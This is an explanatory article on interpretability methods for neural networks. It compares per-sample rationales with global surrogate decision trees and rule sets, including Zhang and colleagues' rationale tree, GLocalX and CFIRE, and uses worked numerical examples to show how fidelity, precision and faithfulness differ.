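# Global rule-tree summaries and per-sample explanations of neural networks and their errors

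## Explaining one prediction and explaining a whole model

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "bird", through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic, often millions of them, without recording what any of them is for. Researchers therefore explain networks after training, at two scales. A *local explanation*, or per-sample explanation, is an account of why the network gave a particular output for one input. A *global summary* is a single model, here a decision tree or a set of rules, that describes the network's behaviour or its errors over a whole set of inputs.

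Explanations of one prediction and of a whole model serve different readers. Mitros and Mac Namee (2018), in *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, sorted existing methods by whether someone wants to know what a model has learned or why it produced a particular behaviour. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, write that a team designing a system to detect credit problems or illnesses wants an overall description of the model, while the system's users mostly care about particular decisions.

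*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) uses one definition for both global and local explanations. Let f be the network, A a region of possible inputs and T a candidate explanation, such as a short list of rules. An error measure L(T, f, A) records how badly T imitates f on A, and a complexity measure Ω(T) records, for example, the number of rules in a list or levels in a tree. T explains f on A if its error is within a small tolerance of the lowest error that any model of the chosen class can reach, and if Ω(T) is under a fixed limit. For a global explanation, A is the whole range of inputs on which people mean to use the network. For a local one, A is the set of inputs within some distance r of the input in question. If no model in the class imitates the network well, a poor imitation can still meet this definition, so the size of the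 error matters too.

### A score as a weighted sum

Many local explanations do something more direct than imitate the network over a neighbourhood: they divide up a single score. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, did this for convolutional neural networks, image classifiers built from filters that each respond to some visual pattern. They first altered the network to push each filter in its last convolutional layer towards a single body part, such as the head. For one image, let x be the list of filter strengths and y the network's score for "bird". Then

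y ≈ g·x + b

where g holds one weight per filter, g·x means "multiply each strength by its weight and add up the results", and b is a constant. The weights are gradients: each entry of g is the rate at which y changes with the matching entry of x, and b is whatever remains.

The complication is that g differs from image to image. The layers between x and y contain units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Once it is settled which units sit at zero, the whole computation collapses into a plain weighted sum. A different image zeroes different units, which gives a different sum. (The sign is "≈" because Zhang and colleagues compress each filter's grid of responses into one number. Without that step the equation is exact.)

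Some invented numbers show the effect. Each cell multiplies a weight by a strength.

| Photograph | Head | Wings | Feet | b | Score y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing bird | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Flying bird | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 3 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 | 3.7 |

Each product is a *contribution* (also called an attribution), the share of one output score that an explanation assigns to one feature. The *rationale* of a prediction is the set of features that contributed to it, with the weight of each. Here the two birds get the same label and nearly equal scores, but the standing bird's rationale is mostly head and the flying bird's is mostly wings.

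A feature's contribution to a prediction depends on the method used to compute it as well as on the network. Gradients are one method, but the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives more space to Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the output changes when the feature is added to each subset of the other features. Because p features have 2^p subsets, practical methods often sample them. The analyst must also decide what the output should be when only some of the features are present, and that decision has a large effect on the result. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, points out that different methods can give conflicting explanations for the same model and input.

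### Reading a tree and measuring it

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on features. An input starts at the top, or root, takes the left or right branch at each test, and ends at a leaf, which holds an answer. Each route from root to leaf is an if-then rule, with the test results along the route joined by "and" after "if", and the leaf's answer after "then". In an example from Takemura and Inoue, one leaf gives "if x₁ ≤ 0.2 and x₂ ≤ 4.5 and x₄ ≤ 2, then class 1". The leaf beside it gives the same rule with the last test reversed and class 0 as the answer. Every input follows exactly one route, so exactly one of a tree's rules applies to it, whereas in a free-standing set of rules, several or none may apply. A tree with h levels of tests has up to 2^h leaves, so ten levels allow up to 1,024 rules.

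A *surrogate* is a simple model trained to imitate the outputs of a complex one. A surrogate tree is trained in the usual way, except that the complex model's outputs replace the true labels. Training then minimises the tree's disagreement with the complex model plus a penalty for the tree's size.

Suppose a bird classifier has labelled 200 photographs, half of them "bird", and an analyst fits a small surrogate tree to those labels. The tree first tests for visible wings and, if there are none, tests for a visible beak.

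| Rule | Photographs covered | Coverage | Network agrees on | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If wings, then "bird" | 80 | 40% | 76 | 95% |
| If no wings but a beak, then "bird" | 30 | 15% | 21 | 70% |
| If neither, then "not bird" | 90 | 45% | 87 | 97% |

The *coverage* of a rule is the share of inputs to which it applies. Its *precision* is the share of those covered inputs for which the rule's statement is true. The *fidelity* of a whole explanation model is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network it explains, here 184 out of 200, or 92%. For a tree, fidelity equals the average of the rules' precisions, weighted by coverage, so a tree with 92% fidelity can contain a rule that fails on three in ten of the photographs it covers.

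A rule's precision depends on which labels it is measured against. The table uses the network's labels, so each rule describes what the network predicts. Takemura and Inoue compute precision against the labels in the dataset, so the rule describes the world instead. If 68 of the 80 winged photographs show birds and the other 12 show aircraft and butterflies, then "if wings, then bird" has a precision of 95% against the network's labels and 85% against the true labels. Authors also use terms differently. Dembinsky and colleagues, for instance, use "fidelity" for how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, and "coverage" for whether a method yields an explanation in every case.

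### Three trees for one classifier

The surrogate above is a tree fitted to the network's outputs. Someone can use it to guess the label the network will give a new photograph, and building it requires only the ability to run the network.

An analyst can also fit a tree to the rationales behind the outputs. Images with similar weights g then share a node, which stores the weights they have in common. Zhang and colleagues built such a tree in 2018. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, a survey from the same year, stresses that the tree shows which filters contributed to the network's prediction and by how much, and is not designed to classify images itself. Building the tree with gradients requires access to the inside of the network.

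A rule tree can also be fitted to predict whether each of the network's outputs is wrong. This error tree sorts photographs into groups by how often the network fails on them, and fitting it requires true labels.

For example, one photograph might show a sparrow at a feeder with its wings folded. In the output tree it falls under "no wings but a beak", so the expected label is "bird". In the rationale tree it would join the standing birds, whose predictions depend mostly on the head. If the network mislabels 20 of the 200 photographs, including 9 of the 30 with a beak and no visible wings, an error tree can place the sparrow in a group with a 30% error rate, compared with 10% overall. A reader cannot work out from one tree what the other two would show.

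### Three kinds of mistake

The feeder photographs also show how the network's mistakes differ from the summary's. Suppose all 30 are real birds. The network labels 21 of them "bird" and misses 9, and those 9 are *the network's mistakes about the world*. The surrogate tree labels all 30 "bird". Its labels for the 9 that the network missed are correct, but they don't match the network's, so they are *the summary's mistakes about the network's output*. Among the aircraft and butterflies, the network and the tree both label the same 8 "bird", so the tree matches the network's output even though the labels are wrong.

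A surrogate's fidelity to a network is a poor guide to how well the surrogate describes the world. A surrogate can do the task better than the network while describing the network imperfectly. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, using bird photographs and a VGG-M network, scores from the handful of nodes just below the root of their tree classified 97.2% of images correctly, against 96.0% for the network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict a number and found cases in which surrogates with high fidelity failed to recover the gains in prediction that set the network apart from simpler models. Several of these surrogates did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

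The remaining kind, *the summary's mistake about the network's reason*, is harder to see. Suppose that in all 200 photographs beaks and feathers appear together or not at all, and that the network's score depends only on feathers. A tree that tests for beaks can then match the network on every photograph, for a fidelity of 100%, while naming the wrong feature every time. The outputs on those photographs cannot reveal the mistake, but the output on a photograph of a turtle, which has a beak and no feathers, probably would.

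Averaging produces the same kind of mistake. The mean of the two birds' weights from the earlier table is 2 for the head, 1.75 for the wings and 1 for the feet. Using these weights for both photographs gives scores of 3.15 and 2.95, so both are still labelled as birds if any score above 2 counts as one. But the flying bird's wings now get a weight of 1.75 instead of 3.0, and its head gets 2 instead of 1. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "phantom populations" for the general problem, in which a single global fit describes an average case that matches none of the actual groups.

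Zhang and colleagues measured this gap for VGG-16 networks on three animal datasets. The four or five nodes just below the root gave scores that were off by 5 to 8% of the score range on average, and they classified 91.5% to 94.4% of images correctly, compared with 95.4% to 96.7% for the networks. But the overlap between the contributions at those nodes and those in each image's own rationale was only 0.21 to 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of that shortfall is deliberate, since the nodes leave out filters that matter little, but the figures are so low that I doubt this explains all of it.

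More recently, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no reading questions in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much each model's confidence in its answer changed. For the median pair of models, one model's confidence accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of deleting sentences in one accounted for only 45% of the variation in those effects in the other. Part of the agreement in confidence arises because both models tend to answer correctly. In one pair, the figure for confidence fell from 66% to 42% and 35% when questions with a true answer of "yes" and those with a true answer of "no" were analysed separately. On questions that both models answered correctly, the deletion effects could even agree more closely than confidence did. The surrogates here are other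 language models, so the numbers do not carry over to trees, but agreement on outputs and agreement on reasons clearly need to be measured separately.

Researchers have worked far more on measuring a surrogate's faithfulness to the model's outputs than its faithfulness to the model's internals. The catalogue by Dembinsky and colleagues lists 34 works that propose ways to check the first and 3 that propose ways to check the second. Looking at an explanation cannot replace these measurements. If a heat map highlights the sky instead of the bird, a viewer cannot tell from the picture whether the explanation is faulty or the network really depends on the sky.

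### The claim about single cases

The difference in scale comes with the claim that a global summary is allowed to be inaccurate for single inputs, while a local explanation is not. Under this claim, the surrogate tree's 16 mismatches with the network in 200 photographs are acceptable, but an explanation of the sparrow photograph must match the network on that photograph.

The definitions alone allow a global summary to match the model's outputs everywhere and a local explanation to be wrong at the input it explains. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* also covers surrogates that reproduce the complex model on every possible input. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to compile a random forest or a boosted ensemble, models that pool the votes of many trees, into a single tree of minimal size with identical outputs. An exact global summary is therefore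 possible, at least for models of that type. A local explanation can satisfy the definition by Fossemò and colleagues with a low error across a neighbourhood, even if it doesn't match the model at the input being explained.

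## How the rationales of many images are merged into one decision tree

The rationale tree of Zhang and colleagues, published in its final form at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019, combines local explanations and global summaries in one structure. Each leaf is the rationale of one training photograph. Each node above the leaves is a *decision mode*, a rationale that a group of photographs shares, and a mode is *generic* if its group is large. Nodes nearer the root explain more predictions, and the paper measures, at several heights, what is lost when a shared rationale replaces the individual ones.

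### Training filters to respond to one part

A rationale such as "mostly head" only makes sense if some filters correspond to heads. In an ordinary network, one filter may respond to both a cat's head and its legs, in which case a weight on that filter has no clear meaning. Zhang and colleagues therefore retrained each network with a *filter loss*, an extra training penalty from *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017).

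A filter's responses to one photograph form an n × n grid of numbers, one for each region of the image. The filter loss compares this grid with n² + 1 templates. There is one template for each position where a part could appear, plus one, negative everywhere, for photographs in which the part is absent. In the template for a given position, the entry at a distance of d steps (horizontal and vertical steps added together) is

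τ · max(1 − 4d/n, −1)

where τ is a small positive constant. The entry is largest at the position itself, reaches zero a quarter of the grid's width away, and stays at −τ from half the width onwards. On a grid 12 cells wide, a response within 2 steps of the peak improves the match and a response more than 3 steps away worsens it.

The loss is the negative mutual information between the grids and the templates. Mutual information is high when a filter's grid makes it fairly certain which template it matches, so training pushes each filter to respond to a single category and at a single place in each photograph. This assumes that a pattern which recurs all over an object is probably a texture and one that occurs once is probably a part, so nobody has to label the parts. The network also masks each grid with the template centred on the filter's strongest response, deleting every response a quarter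 of the grid's width or more from the peak.

The filters match parts only roughly. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2017 by finding the named part that each filter matched most often. They counted a match if the filter's region and the part overlapped by more than 0.2 of the area that the two covered together, which is a lenient threshold. For VGG-16 networks on six kinds of animal, retraining raised the average match rate from 49.5% to 77.0%, so the filters still missed their best part in almost a quarter of the photographs that contained it. For VGG-S networks, it raised the rate from 25.7% to only 39.0%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, add that a filter may match a piece of a named part or the joint between two parts.

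Retraining also changes the network being explained. On CUB200-2011, a dataset of about 11,800 bird photographs, the ordinary VGG-16 network separated birds from other images with 98.9% accuracy and the retrained one with 96.5%. When VGG-16 had to tell six kinds of animal apart, however, the retrained version did better, with 91.6% against 89.7%. The tree explains the retrained network, so someone who wanted to understand the ordinary one would have to assume that the two work in similar ways.

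### Finding a shared direction

Zhang and colleagues divide each photograph's vector of gradient weights, g, by its length, and divide the score and the constant by the same number. Comparisons between photographs then depend on the filters' relative weights rather than the overall size of the weights.

Here is an invented case with three filters and three photographs. To keep it simple, each photograph's own constant is zero.

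| Photograph | Weights g (head, wing, feet) | Strengths x (head, wing, feet) | Score g·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 2.2 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 1.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0.5, 2, 1) | 2.0 |

A node that covers all three needs one set of weights. The method starts from a shared direction ḡ, the list of length 1 that has the largest total cosine similarity to the individual rationales. For lists of length 1, cosine similarity is just the sum of the products of matching entries, and it equals 1 if the lists are identical. The total is therefore g₁·ḡ + g₂·ḡ + g₃·ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)·ḡ, which is largest when ḡ points the same way as the sum of the three lists. That sum is (1.4, 2.0, 0.8), its length is about 2.57, and dividing by the length gives

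ḡ ≈ (0.55, 0.78, 0.31).

The similarities to the three photographs are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.72. Like the average of the standing and flying birds, ḡ matches none of the photographs it covers, because the network used no feet in photographs 1 and 2 and no head in photograph 3.

### Dropping filters

The next step shortens the explanation. A binary mask α, with a 1 for each filter to keep and a 0 for each filter to drop, multiplies ḡ entry by entry to give the mode's final weights w. The method chooses α and a constant b to minimise

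average of (w·x + b − y)² + λ × (number of filters kept)

over the photographs in the group, where y is the network's score. In the experiments λ was one millionth of the square root of the number of photographs in the group.

In the invented case, the feet filter has a strength of 1 in every photograph, so keeping it would add 0.31 to every score, which the constant b can do instead. Dropping the feet leaves the average squared error at 0.011 and slightly reduces the penalty. Dropping the head or the wing raises the error to more than 0.11, whatever else the mask keeps. The best mask is therefore (1, 1, 0), and the finished mode has weights of about (0.55, 0.78, 0) with b ≈ 0.19.

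A reader of this mode would conclude that the network recognises these birds by head and wings. That is badly wrong for photograph 3, because the mode omits the feet filter, which has the largest weight in that photograph's rationale and contributes 0.8 of its score of 2.0. It also assigns 0.27 to the head, which contributed nothing. Yet the mode estimates the score as 2.02, a smaller error than for the other two photographs (2.06 instead of 2.2, and 1.52 instead of 1.4). This can happen because α and b only have to reproduce the scores, and that step doesn't compare the mode's weights with those of any individual photograph. Whether small contributions are safe to drop in general is a separate question, since "small" here means small for the group.

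### Choosing which modes to merge

At the start, every photograph of the target category is a leaf that hangs directly from the root. Each step takes two of the nodes just below the root and puts a new node above them, which covers the photographs of both and gets its own ḡ, α and b. The choice of pair depends on the objective

E = [∏ P(xᵢ) / ∏ Q(xᵢ)] · e^(−β|V|)

where the products run over the bird photographs, |V| is the number of nodes just below the root, and β is 1 in the experiments. P(xᵢ) is a probability that the current tree gives to photograph i:

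P(xᵢ) = e^(γh(xᵢ)) / ∑ⱼ e^(γh(xⱼ))

Here h(xᵢ) is the score that photograph i gets from its best node just below the root, and γ is a scaling constant. The sum in the denominator runs over all training images, with or without birds. Q is the same probability under the starting tree. The fraction in E rewards *discrimination*, meaning high scores for birds relative to everything else, and the last factor penalises the number of modes.

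A merge removes one node from just below the root, which adds 1 to log E. It also replaces two specific modes with a vaguer one, which usually lowers the probabilities. A merge therefore raises E if the sum of the log probabilities falls by less than 1, which means that the product of the probabilities keeps more than about 37% of its value. The algorithm computes the gain for every pair and divides it by the number of photographs in the two groups, which favours small groups while gains are positive. It merges the pair with the highest result and repeats until no merge would raise E. The algorithm is greedy and never undoes a merge, so the final tree is not guaranteed to have the highest possible E.

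In the invented example, photographs 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.96, while their similarities with photograph 3 are 0.36 and 0.48. Suppose photographs 1 and 2 merge first, into a mode with weights (0.71, 0.71, 0), and photograph 3 joins them one level up, under the head-and-wings mode.

### Explaining a new image

Explaining a new photograph involves running the network on it, computing the photograph's g, and following the tree down from the root. At each node, the path continues to the child whose weights have the highest cosine similarity to g. If g is (0.1, 0.5, 0.86), the path first goes to the head-and-wings mode, the root's only child. Of that mode's children, the pair has a similarity of 0.42 to g and photograph 3 has a similarity of 0.99, so the path ends at photograph 3. The general explanation on this path is "head and wings", and the specific one is "wings and feet".

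At any node on the path, multiplying the node's weights by the photograph's filter strengths gives each filter's contribution. People assign each filter to a part after training, so that these can be turned into contributions of parts. For the CUB200 birds, Zhang and colleagues assigned each filter to the nearest of four landmarks: breast, forehead, nape and tail.

A photograph's path through the tree depends on g, so the tree cannot replace a local explanation. Anyone who can use the tree already has the photograph's rationale. The tree also shows how common that rationale is and which other photographs share it, and it gives a shorter list of filters.

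### What each level gains and loses

Zhang and colleagues tested levels of the tree separately by removing all the nodes above a level and attaching that level to the root. They used AlexNet and three VGG networks, which are older image classifiers. The table gives the results for VGG-16 on the CUB200 birds, on which the retrained network was 96.5% accurate. "Fit" is again the overlap with the contributions in each photograph's own rationale, and "score error" is how far off the mode is on average, as a share of the score range.

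| Level | Modes | Fit | Score error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd (just below the root) | 5 | 0.21 | 7.5% | 91.5% |
| 5th | 32 | 0.26 | 9.9% | 92.2% |
| 10th | 64 | 0.28 | 10.1% | 88.3% |
| 50th | 230 | 0.33 | 8.7% | 88.6% |
| 100th | 430 | 0.37 | 8.3% | 88.9% |
| Leaves | one per bird photograph | 1.00 | 0% | 85.3% |

Lower levels of the tree describe individual rationales better but classify less accurately. The fit improves slowly. Of the nine combinations of network and dataset, the one with the worst fit improved only from 0.21 with 5 modes to 0.37 with 430, which are too many for a good summary. The other eight had fits between 0.52 and 0.82 at the hundredth level. In all nine, the leaves classified less accurately than the nodes just below the root, by 3.7 to 6.6 percentage points.

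The fit at the leaves is 1.00 by construction, because a leaf's weights are the photograph's own g and the fit score uses that same g as the correct answer. The score error at the leaves is zero for the same reason.

The leaf level has perfect rationales but is the worst at recognising birds. Zhang and colleagues explain that their method looks for common modes within one category and ignores random images, whereas classifier training concentrates on telling the two apart. The figures fit this explanation, because the score error is averaged over bird photographs only and is zero at the leaves. The lost accuracy must therefore come from other photographs, presumably those without birds. The method does not ignore these images entirely, since they appear in the denominator of P, but they affect only the choice of merges, and no merge has taken place at the leaves. Their influence on merging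 would also explain why accuracy tends to be higher near the root, although the paper has no experiment that isolates the effect of merging.

### Two measures of the same rationale

The fit of 0.21 seems at odds with another result in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues also measured errors in the contributions of whole parts. They removed the responses of all the filters for a part, such as the breast, and compared the fall in the network's score with the contribution that the tree gave to that part. For the CUB200 birds, the error at the second level was 0.028 for the breast, 0.013 for the nape, 0.005 for the tail and 0.004 for the forehead, an average of 0.013. The average at the hundredth level was 0.009, so on this measure the five modes at the second level look nearly as good as the several hundred at the hundredth.

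A large part of the disagreement may come from the arithmetic. As printed, the error for a part is

average of (estimated contribution − measured contribution) / average score

with no absolute value, so an overstatement in one photograph can cancel an understatement in another. The head in the invented case shows how. The merged mode misstates its contribution by −0.51 in photograph 1, −0.06 in photograph 2 and +0.27 in photograph 3. The signed average is about −0.10, or 5% of the average score. The average size of the misses is 0.28, or 15%. All the part errors in the paper are positive, which could mean that the computation took absolute values somewhere that the formula doesn't show. If it took them for each photograph before averaging, this objection fails.

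Two other features of the measure keep the reported errors low. It adds up the filters for each part, which lets their errors cancel within a single photograph, and a VGG-16 network has 512 filters in the relevant layer but only four parts. It also measures error relative to the whole score, so a part that contributes little can have a small error even if the tree gets most of that contribution wrong.

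Errors can't cancel this way in the fit score. For each photograph, it compares the two sets of contributions filter by filter and divides the smaller value by the larger. Overstatement and understatement therefore both lower the score, and errors in one photograph can't offset errors in another. The printed formula doesn't specify how to combine the filters, but the usual way is to divide the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. In the invented example, the three photographs have fits of 0.71, 0.95 and 0.51.

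One advantage of the part errors is that they rest on an intervention in the network. The fit score only measures how far a mode departs from the gradient rationale, so it can be high even when gradients are a poor account of the prediction. Measuring part errors at the leaves would have tested how well the gradients themselves predict the effect of removing a part, but the published errors stop at the hundredth level. The fit score is still more relevant to whether a mode gives the right reason for a particular photograph.

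### Limits and later work

Zhang and colleagues call the tree an approximate explanation, partly because unrelated things can activate a filter in difficult images and partly because each mode leaves out minor filters. In the invented case, averaging seems to be another reason. Replacing photograph 3's own weights with ḡ lowers its fit from 1.00 to 0.64, and applying the mask then lowers it to 0.51.

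They also state that the filter loss is incompatible with the skip connections in residual networks. A skip connection carries the output of one layer past the next few layers and adds it back in, so a single filter's grid ends up with patterns from several filters. Zhang and colleagues gave this as a reason for not testing such networks in 2017. "Incompatible" was too strong, since the older filter loss was later shown to work on ResNet-18, a residual network. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reports those results, in which accuracy on single animal categories fell from 97.8% to 93.3%. That paper has the same corresponding author as the tree paper.

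Shen and colleagues also aimed to train meaningful filters without part labels, but they dropped the rule of one filter per part. Networks usually represent a part with several filters together, so the newer loss sorts the filters into groups, five of them for birds. It rewards filters for responding similarly across images to others in their group and differently from those in other groups. The older loss used templates with a single peak, which confined filters to what the paper calls "ball-like areas". The newer loss has no such templates, so a group can represent a region such as the sky. It also reduces accuracy less. On ResNet-18, the newer loss reached 96.9%, compared with 93.3% for the older one. Shen and colleagues evaluated the filters and the accuracy but did not build a new tree of rationales from the filters.

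Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, objected that Zhang's method requires retraining the entire network before explaining it, and built a decision tree without doing so. They trained simple linear classifiers to detect labelled concepts, such as "wheel" or "eyebrow", from the activity in one layer of ResNet-50, a larger residual network. They discarded classifiers with an accuracy below 75%, then fitted an ordinary decision tree to predict the network's output from the presence or absence of the remaining concepts. They tested this on a task with four classes (flower, dog, car and person), for which they retrained only the network's final layer. A tree with at most five levels of tests agreed with the network on 91.3% of images.

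That tree is much easier to read than 430 lists of filter weights. One of its rules classifies an image with a wheel as a car, and another classifies an image with an eyebrow and no wheel as a person. But Chyung and colleagues fitted the tree to outputs rather than to rationales, so it is a surrogate. Its wheel test shows that the layer contains information about wheels and that this information is associated with the answer "car", but it doesn't show how much a wheel added to the score of any particular photograph.

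## Other ways of building global rules from local explanations

Zhang and colleagues merged rationales by averaging lists of filter weights. Other methods start from different kinds of local explanation: a table of contributions, a short rule, a set of important features, or a small model that approximates the network near one input. The kind of explanation affects what the global summary can express and what it loses.

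Some surrogates, such as the concept tree of Chyung and colleagues, use no local explanations. An early example is TREPAN (Craven and Shavlik, 1996). According to *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021), TREPAN runs the network on the training inputs and on randomly generated extra ones, then fits a decision tree to the resulting labels. It favours tests that separate the labels well and keep the tree's outputs close to the network's. The extra inputs ensure that even the lowest tests are chosen using many examples. In the soft decision tree of Frosst and Hinton (2017), each test weighs all the input values together and gives a probability of branching right instead of a yes or no. Both kinds of tree learn only from the network's outputs, so they can make the same mistake as the beak-testing tree.

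### Combining contributions

In 2018, Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka proposed GIRP, short for "global model interpretation via recursive partitioning". It starts from a table with a row for each input and a column for each feature, where each cell holds the feature's contribution to that input's score. GIRP then grows a tree whose tests use the input values. At each node, it picks the test that produces the largest difference in the tested feature's average contribution between the two resulting groups.

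The standing and flying birds from the first table are a small example, with the filter strengths as inputs. Wings contribute 0.1 to the standing bird's score and 3.0 to the flying bird's, a difference of 2.9. The difference is 2.2 for the head and 0.8 for the feet, so the tree tests the wings first. Because the tests use input values, a reader can place a new input in this tree without explaining it first, unlike in Zhang's tree. However, larger groups still get average contributions, which have the same drawback as Zhang's averaged weights.

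Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (*Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, 2018) derived rules to explain a network that sorts newsgroup posts into four topics (space, medicine, electronics and cryptography). For each post, they multiplied each word's value by the gradient of the predicted topic's score and kept only the sign, which is 1 if the word is present and raises the score, −1 if it is present and lowers the score, and 0 if it is absent. They cut the 30,346 words to 1,000 and used RIPPER, a standard rule-learning algorithm, to predict the network's topic from the signs. RIPPER adds conditions to a rule until it fits one part of the data closely, then deletes the conditions that don't help on another part. It then sets aside the inputs that the rule covers and starts on the next rule.

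One of the resulting rules assigns a post to electronics partly because the word "medication" is absent, which makes medicine less likely. Averaged over the four topics, the rules had a precision of 0.95, so they were usually right when they applied. Their recall was 0.69, meaning they missed almost a third of the posts the network put in a topic. The F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.80.

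The 0.80 is also a best case, because Sushil and colleagues kept the rules with the highest score, and the results varied a lot with RIPPER's settings, with standard deviations of 10% to 18% depending on the topic. Applying these rules to a new post requires running the network on it, because the signs depend on the topic the network predicts.

### Merging local rules in pairs

GLocalX, the method of Setzu and colleagues, starts from rules. A separate method called LORE explains each input by generating others nearby, labelling them with the model, fitting a small decision tree to the labels and reading off the rule for the original input. GLocalX then does the following:

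1. It measures how similar two sets of rules are by dividing the number of inputs that both cover by the number that at least one covers. At the start, each set contains a single local rule.
2. It merges the most similar pair, using a batch of inputs to see which rules agree and which conflict.
3. It keeps the merged set if a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules is at least as good as before. Otherwise it tries the next pair.
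4. When no merge passes this test, it stops and discards the rules with the lowest fidelity.

Rules with the same outcome are *joined*, which widens the ranges of the features they share and drops any condition that only one of them has. Suppose one rule denies loans to office clerks aged 50 or over, and another denies loans of more than 5,000 to anyone aged 40 or over. Their join denies loans to everyone aged 40 or over, including a 45-year-old manager who wants to borrow 1,000, whom neither original rule covered.

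If two rules cover the same input but have different outcomes, GLocalX *cuts* the one with lower fidelity. In an example from the paper, the stronger rule denies loans of at least 10,000 to unemployed people aged 25 or over. The weaker one accepts managers aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. After the cut, the weaker rule accepts only managers aged 20 to 25 who ask for between 8,000 and 10,000. The cut removes more than the overlap because it treats each feature separately. The weaker rule no longer covers a 40-year-old manager who asks for 9,000, even though the stronger rule applies only to loans of at least 10,000. If no rule covers an input, GLocalX gives it the majority answer.

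On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their risk scores for reoffending, GLocalX reduced 1,515 local rules to six, which matched the output of a random forest on 86% of inputs. The forest was only 54.8% accurate, so the six rules predict its output much better than they predict the defendants' actual labels. Setzu and colleagues acknowledge that their global rules can be less accurate for a single input than that input's local rule, because merging changes the rules.

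### Combining sets of important features

A feature's contribution can also be reduced to whether it mattered for a given input. CEGA (Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2022) looks for features that often matter together, then for associations between their values and the predicted class. According to *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025), CEGA works only for problems with two classes, and its code considers combinations of at most three features by default.

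CFIRE, their own method, has neither limit. It works on data in tables and can use any local explainer that identifies important features. It treats each class separately:

1. **Mark the important features.** CFIRE takes the inputs that the network assigned to the class and computes their contributions. A feature is important for an input if its contribution, ignoring the sign, is more than 1% of the total.
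2. **Find recurring combinations.** It lists the *closed frequent itemsets*, a shortened list of the feature sets that are important together in at least 1% of the class's inputs.
3. **Draw boxes.** For each combination, it takes the inputs whose important features include the whole combination, and records the lowest and highest value of each feature in it. These ranges form a box. If the box also contains inputs from other classes, a decision tree with at most seven levels divides it into smaller boxes that mostly exclude them.
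4. **Choose boxes.** It picks the box that covers the most inputs of the class, then the one that covers the most of those remaining, and so on. This is the standard greedy method for the *set cover* problem. Finding the smallest possible selection would take too long.

Müller and colleagues illustrate the second step with six inputs and five features, a to e. The sets of important features are bce, abde, abde, abce, abcde and bcd, and a combination is frequent if it occurs in at least three of the six. There are 19 frequent combinations. One of them, bde, occurs three times, always together with a, so listing it adds nothing to listing abde. A frequent combination is *closed* if adding any other feature would make it rarer, and only seven of the 19 are closed.

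| Closed combination | Inputs that contain it | Frequent combinations it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| b | 6 | b |
| be | 5 | e, be |
| abe | 4 | a, ab, ae, abe |
| bc | 4 | c, bc |
| bd | 4 | d, bd |
| bce | 3 | ce, bce |
| abde | 3 | ad, de, abd, ade, bde, abde |

A closed combination of features is the largest one that occurs in a given group of inputs. Keeping only closed combinations leaves fewer to consider, and the reduction grows quickly with the number of features. If 20 features are often important together, so is every subset of them, which makes more than a million combinations. CEGA avoids this by capping combinations at three features, but a rule with three conditions places no limit on any other feature, and Müller and colleagues found that the resulting boxes were too general. Closed combinations give rules more conditions and therefore narrower boxes.

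CFIRE's output can be very short. For one network trained on blood donor records, it produced two boxes. The network predicts no further donation if the total amount given is between 250 and 4,250. It predicts another donation if the amount is between 1,250 and 8,500 and the last donation was one to four months ago. Some donors fall in both boxes, and for them CFIRE uses the more accurate of the two. A donor who has given 10,000 falls in neither, because CFIRE doesn't extend boxes beyond the inputs it was given.

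### How well CFIRE's rules match

Two equally accurate networks may give the same answer for different reasons, so Müller and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of 14 datasets, 700 in all. They ran CFIRE with three local explainers and kept whichever rules best matched the network on the inputs used to build them. For 687 of the 700 networks, CFIRE produced at least one rule for every class, with better than chance precision overall. Anchors, which generates local rules and then selects some of them, did so for only 136 networks when limited to about the same number of rules. Without that limit, it succeeded for 635 but used about 2.2 times as many rules.

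CFIRE's average F-score on new inputs was at least 0.75 on 11 of the 14 datasets and fell to 0.41 on the worst, where the networks were only 42% accurate. CEGA scored between 0.09 and 0.57 on the seven two-class datasets. Anchors without a limit had better F-scores and precision than CFIRE on eight of the 14 datasets, so CFIRE's main advantage is getting close to those results with fewer rules. Its boxes also leave some inputs without a rule. On one nine-class dataset, its precision was 0.99 but its F-score was 0.85.

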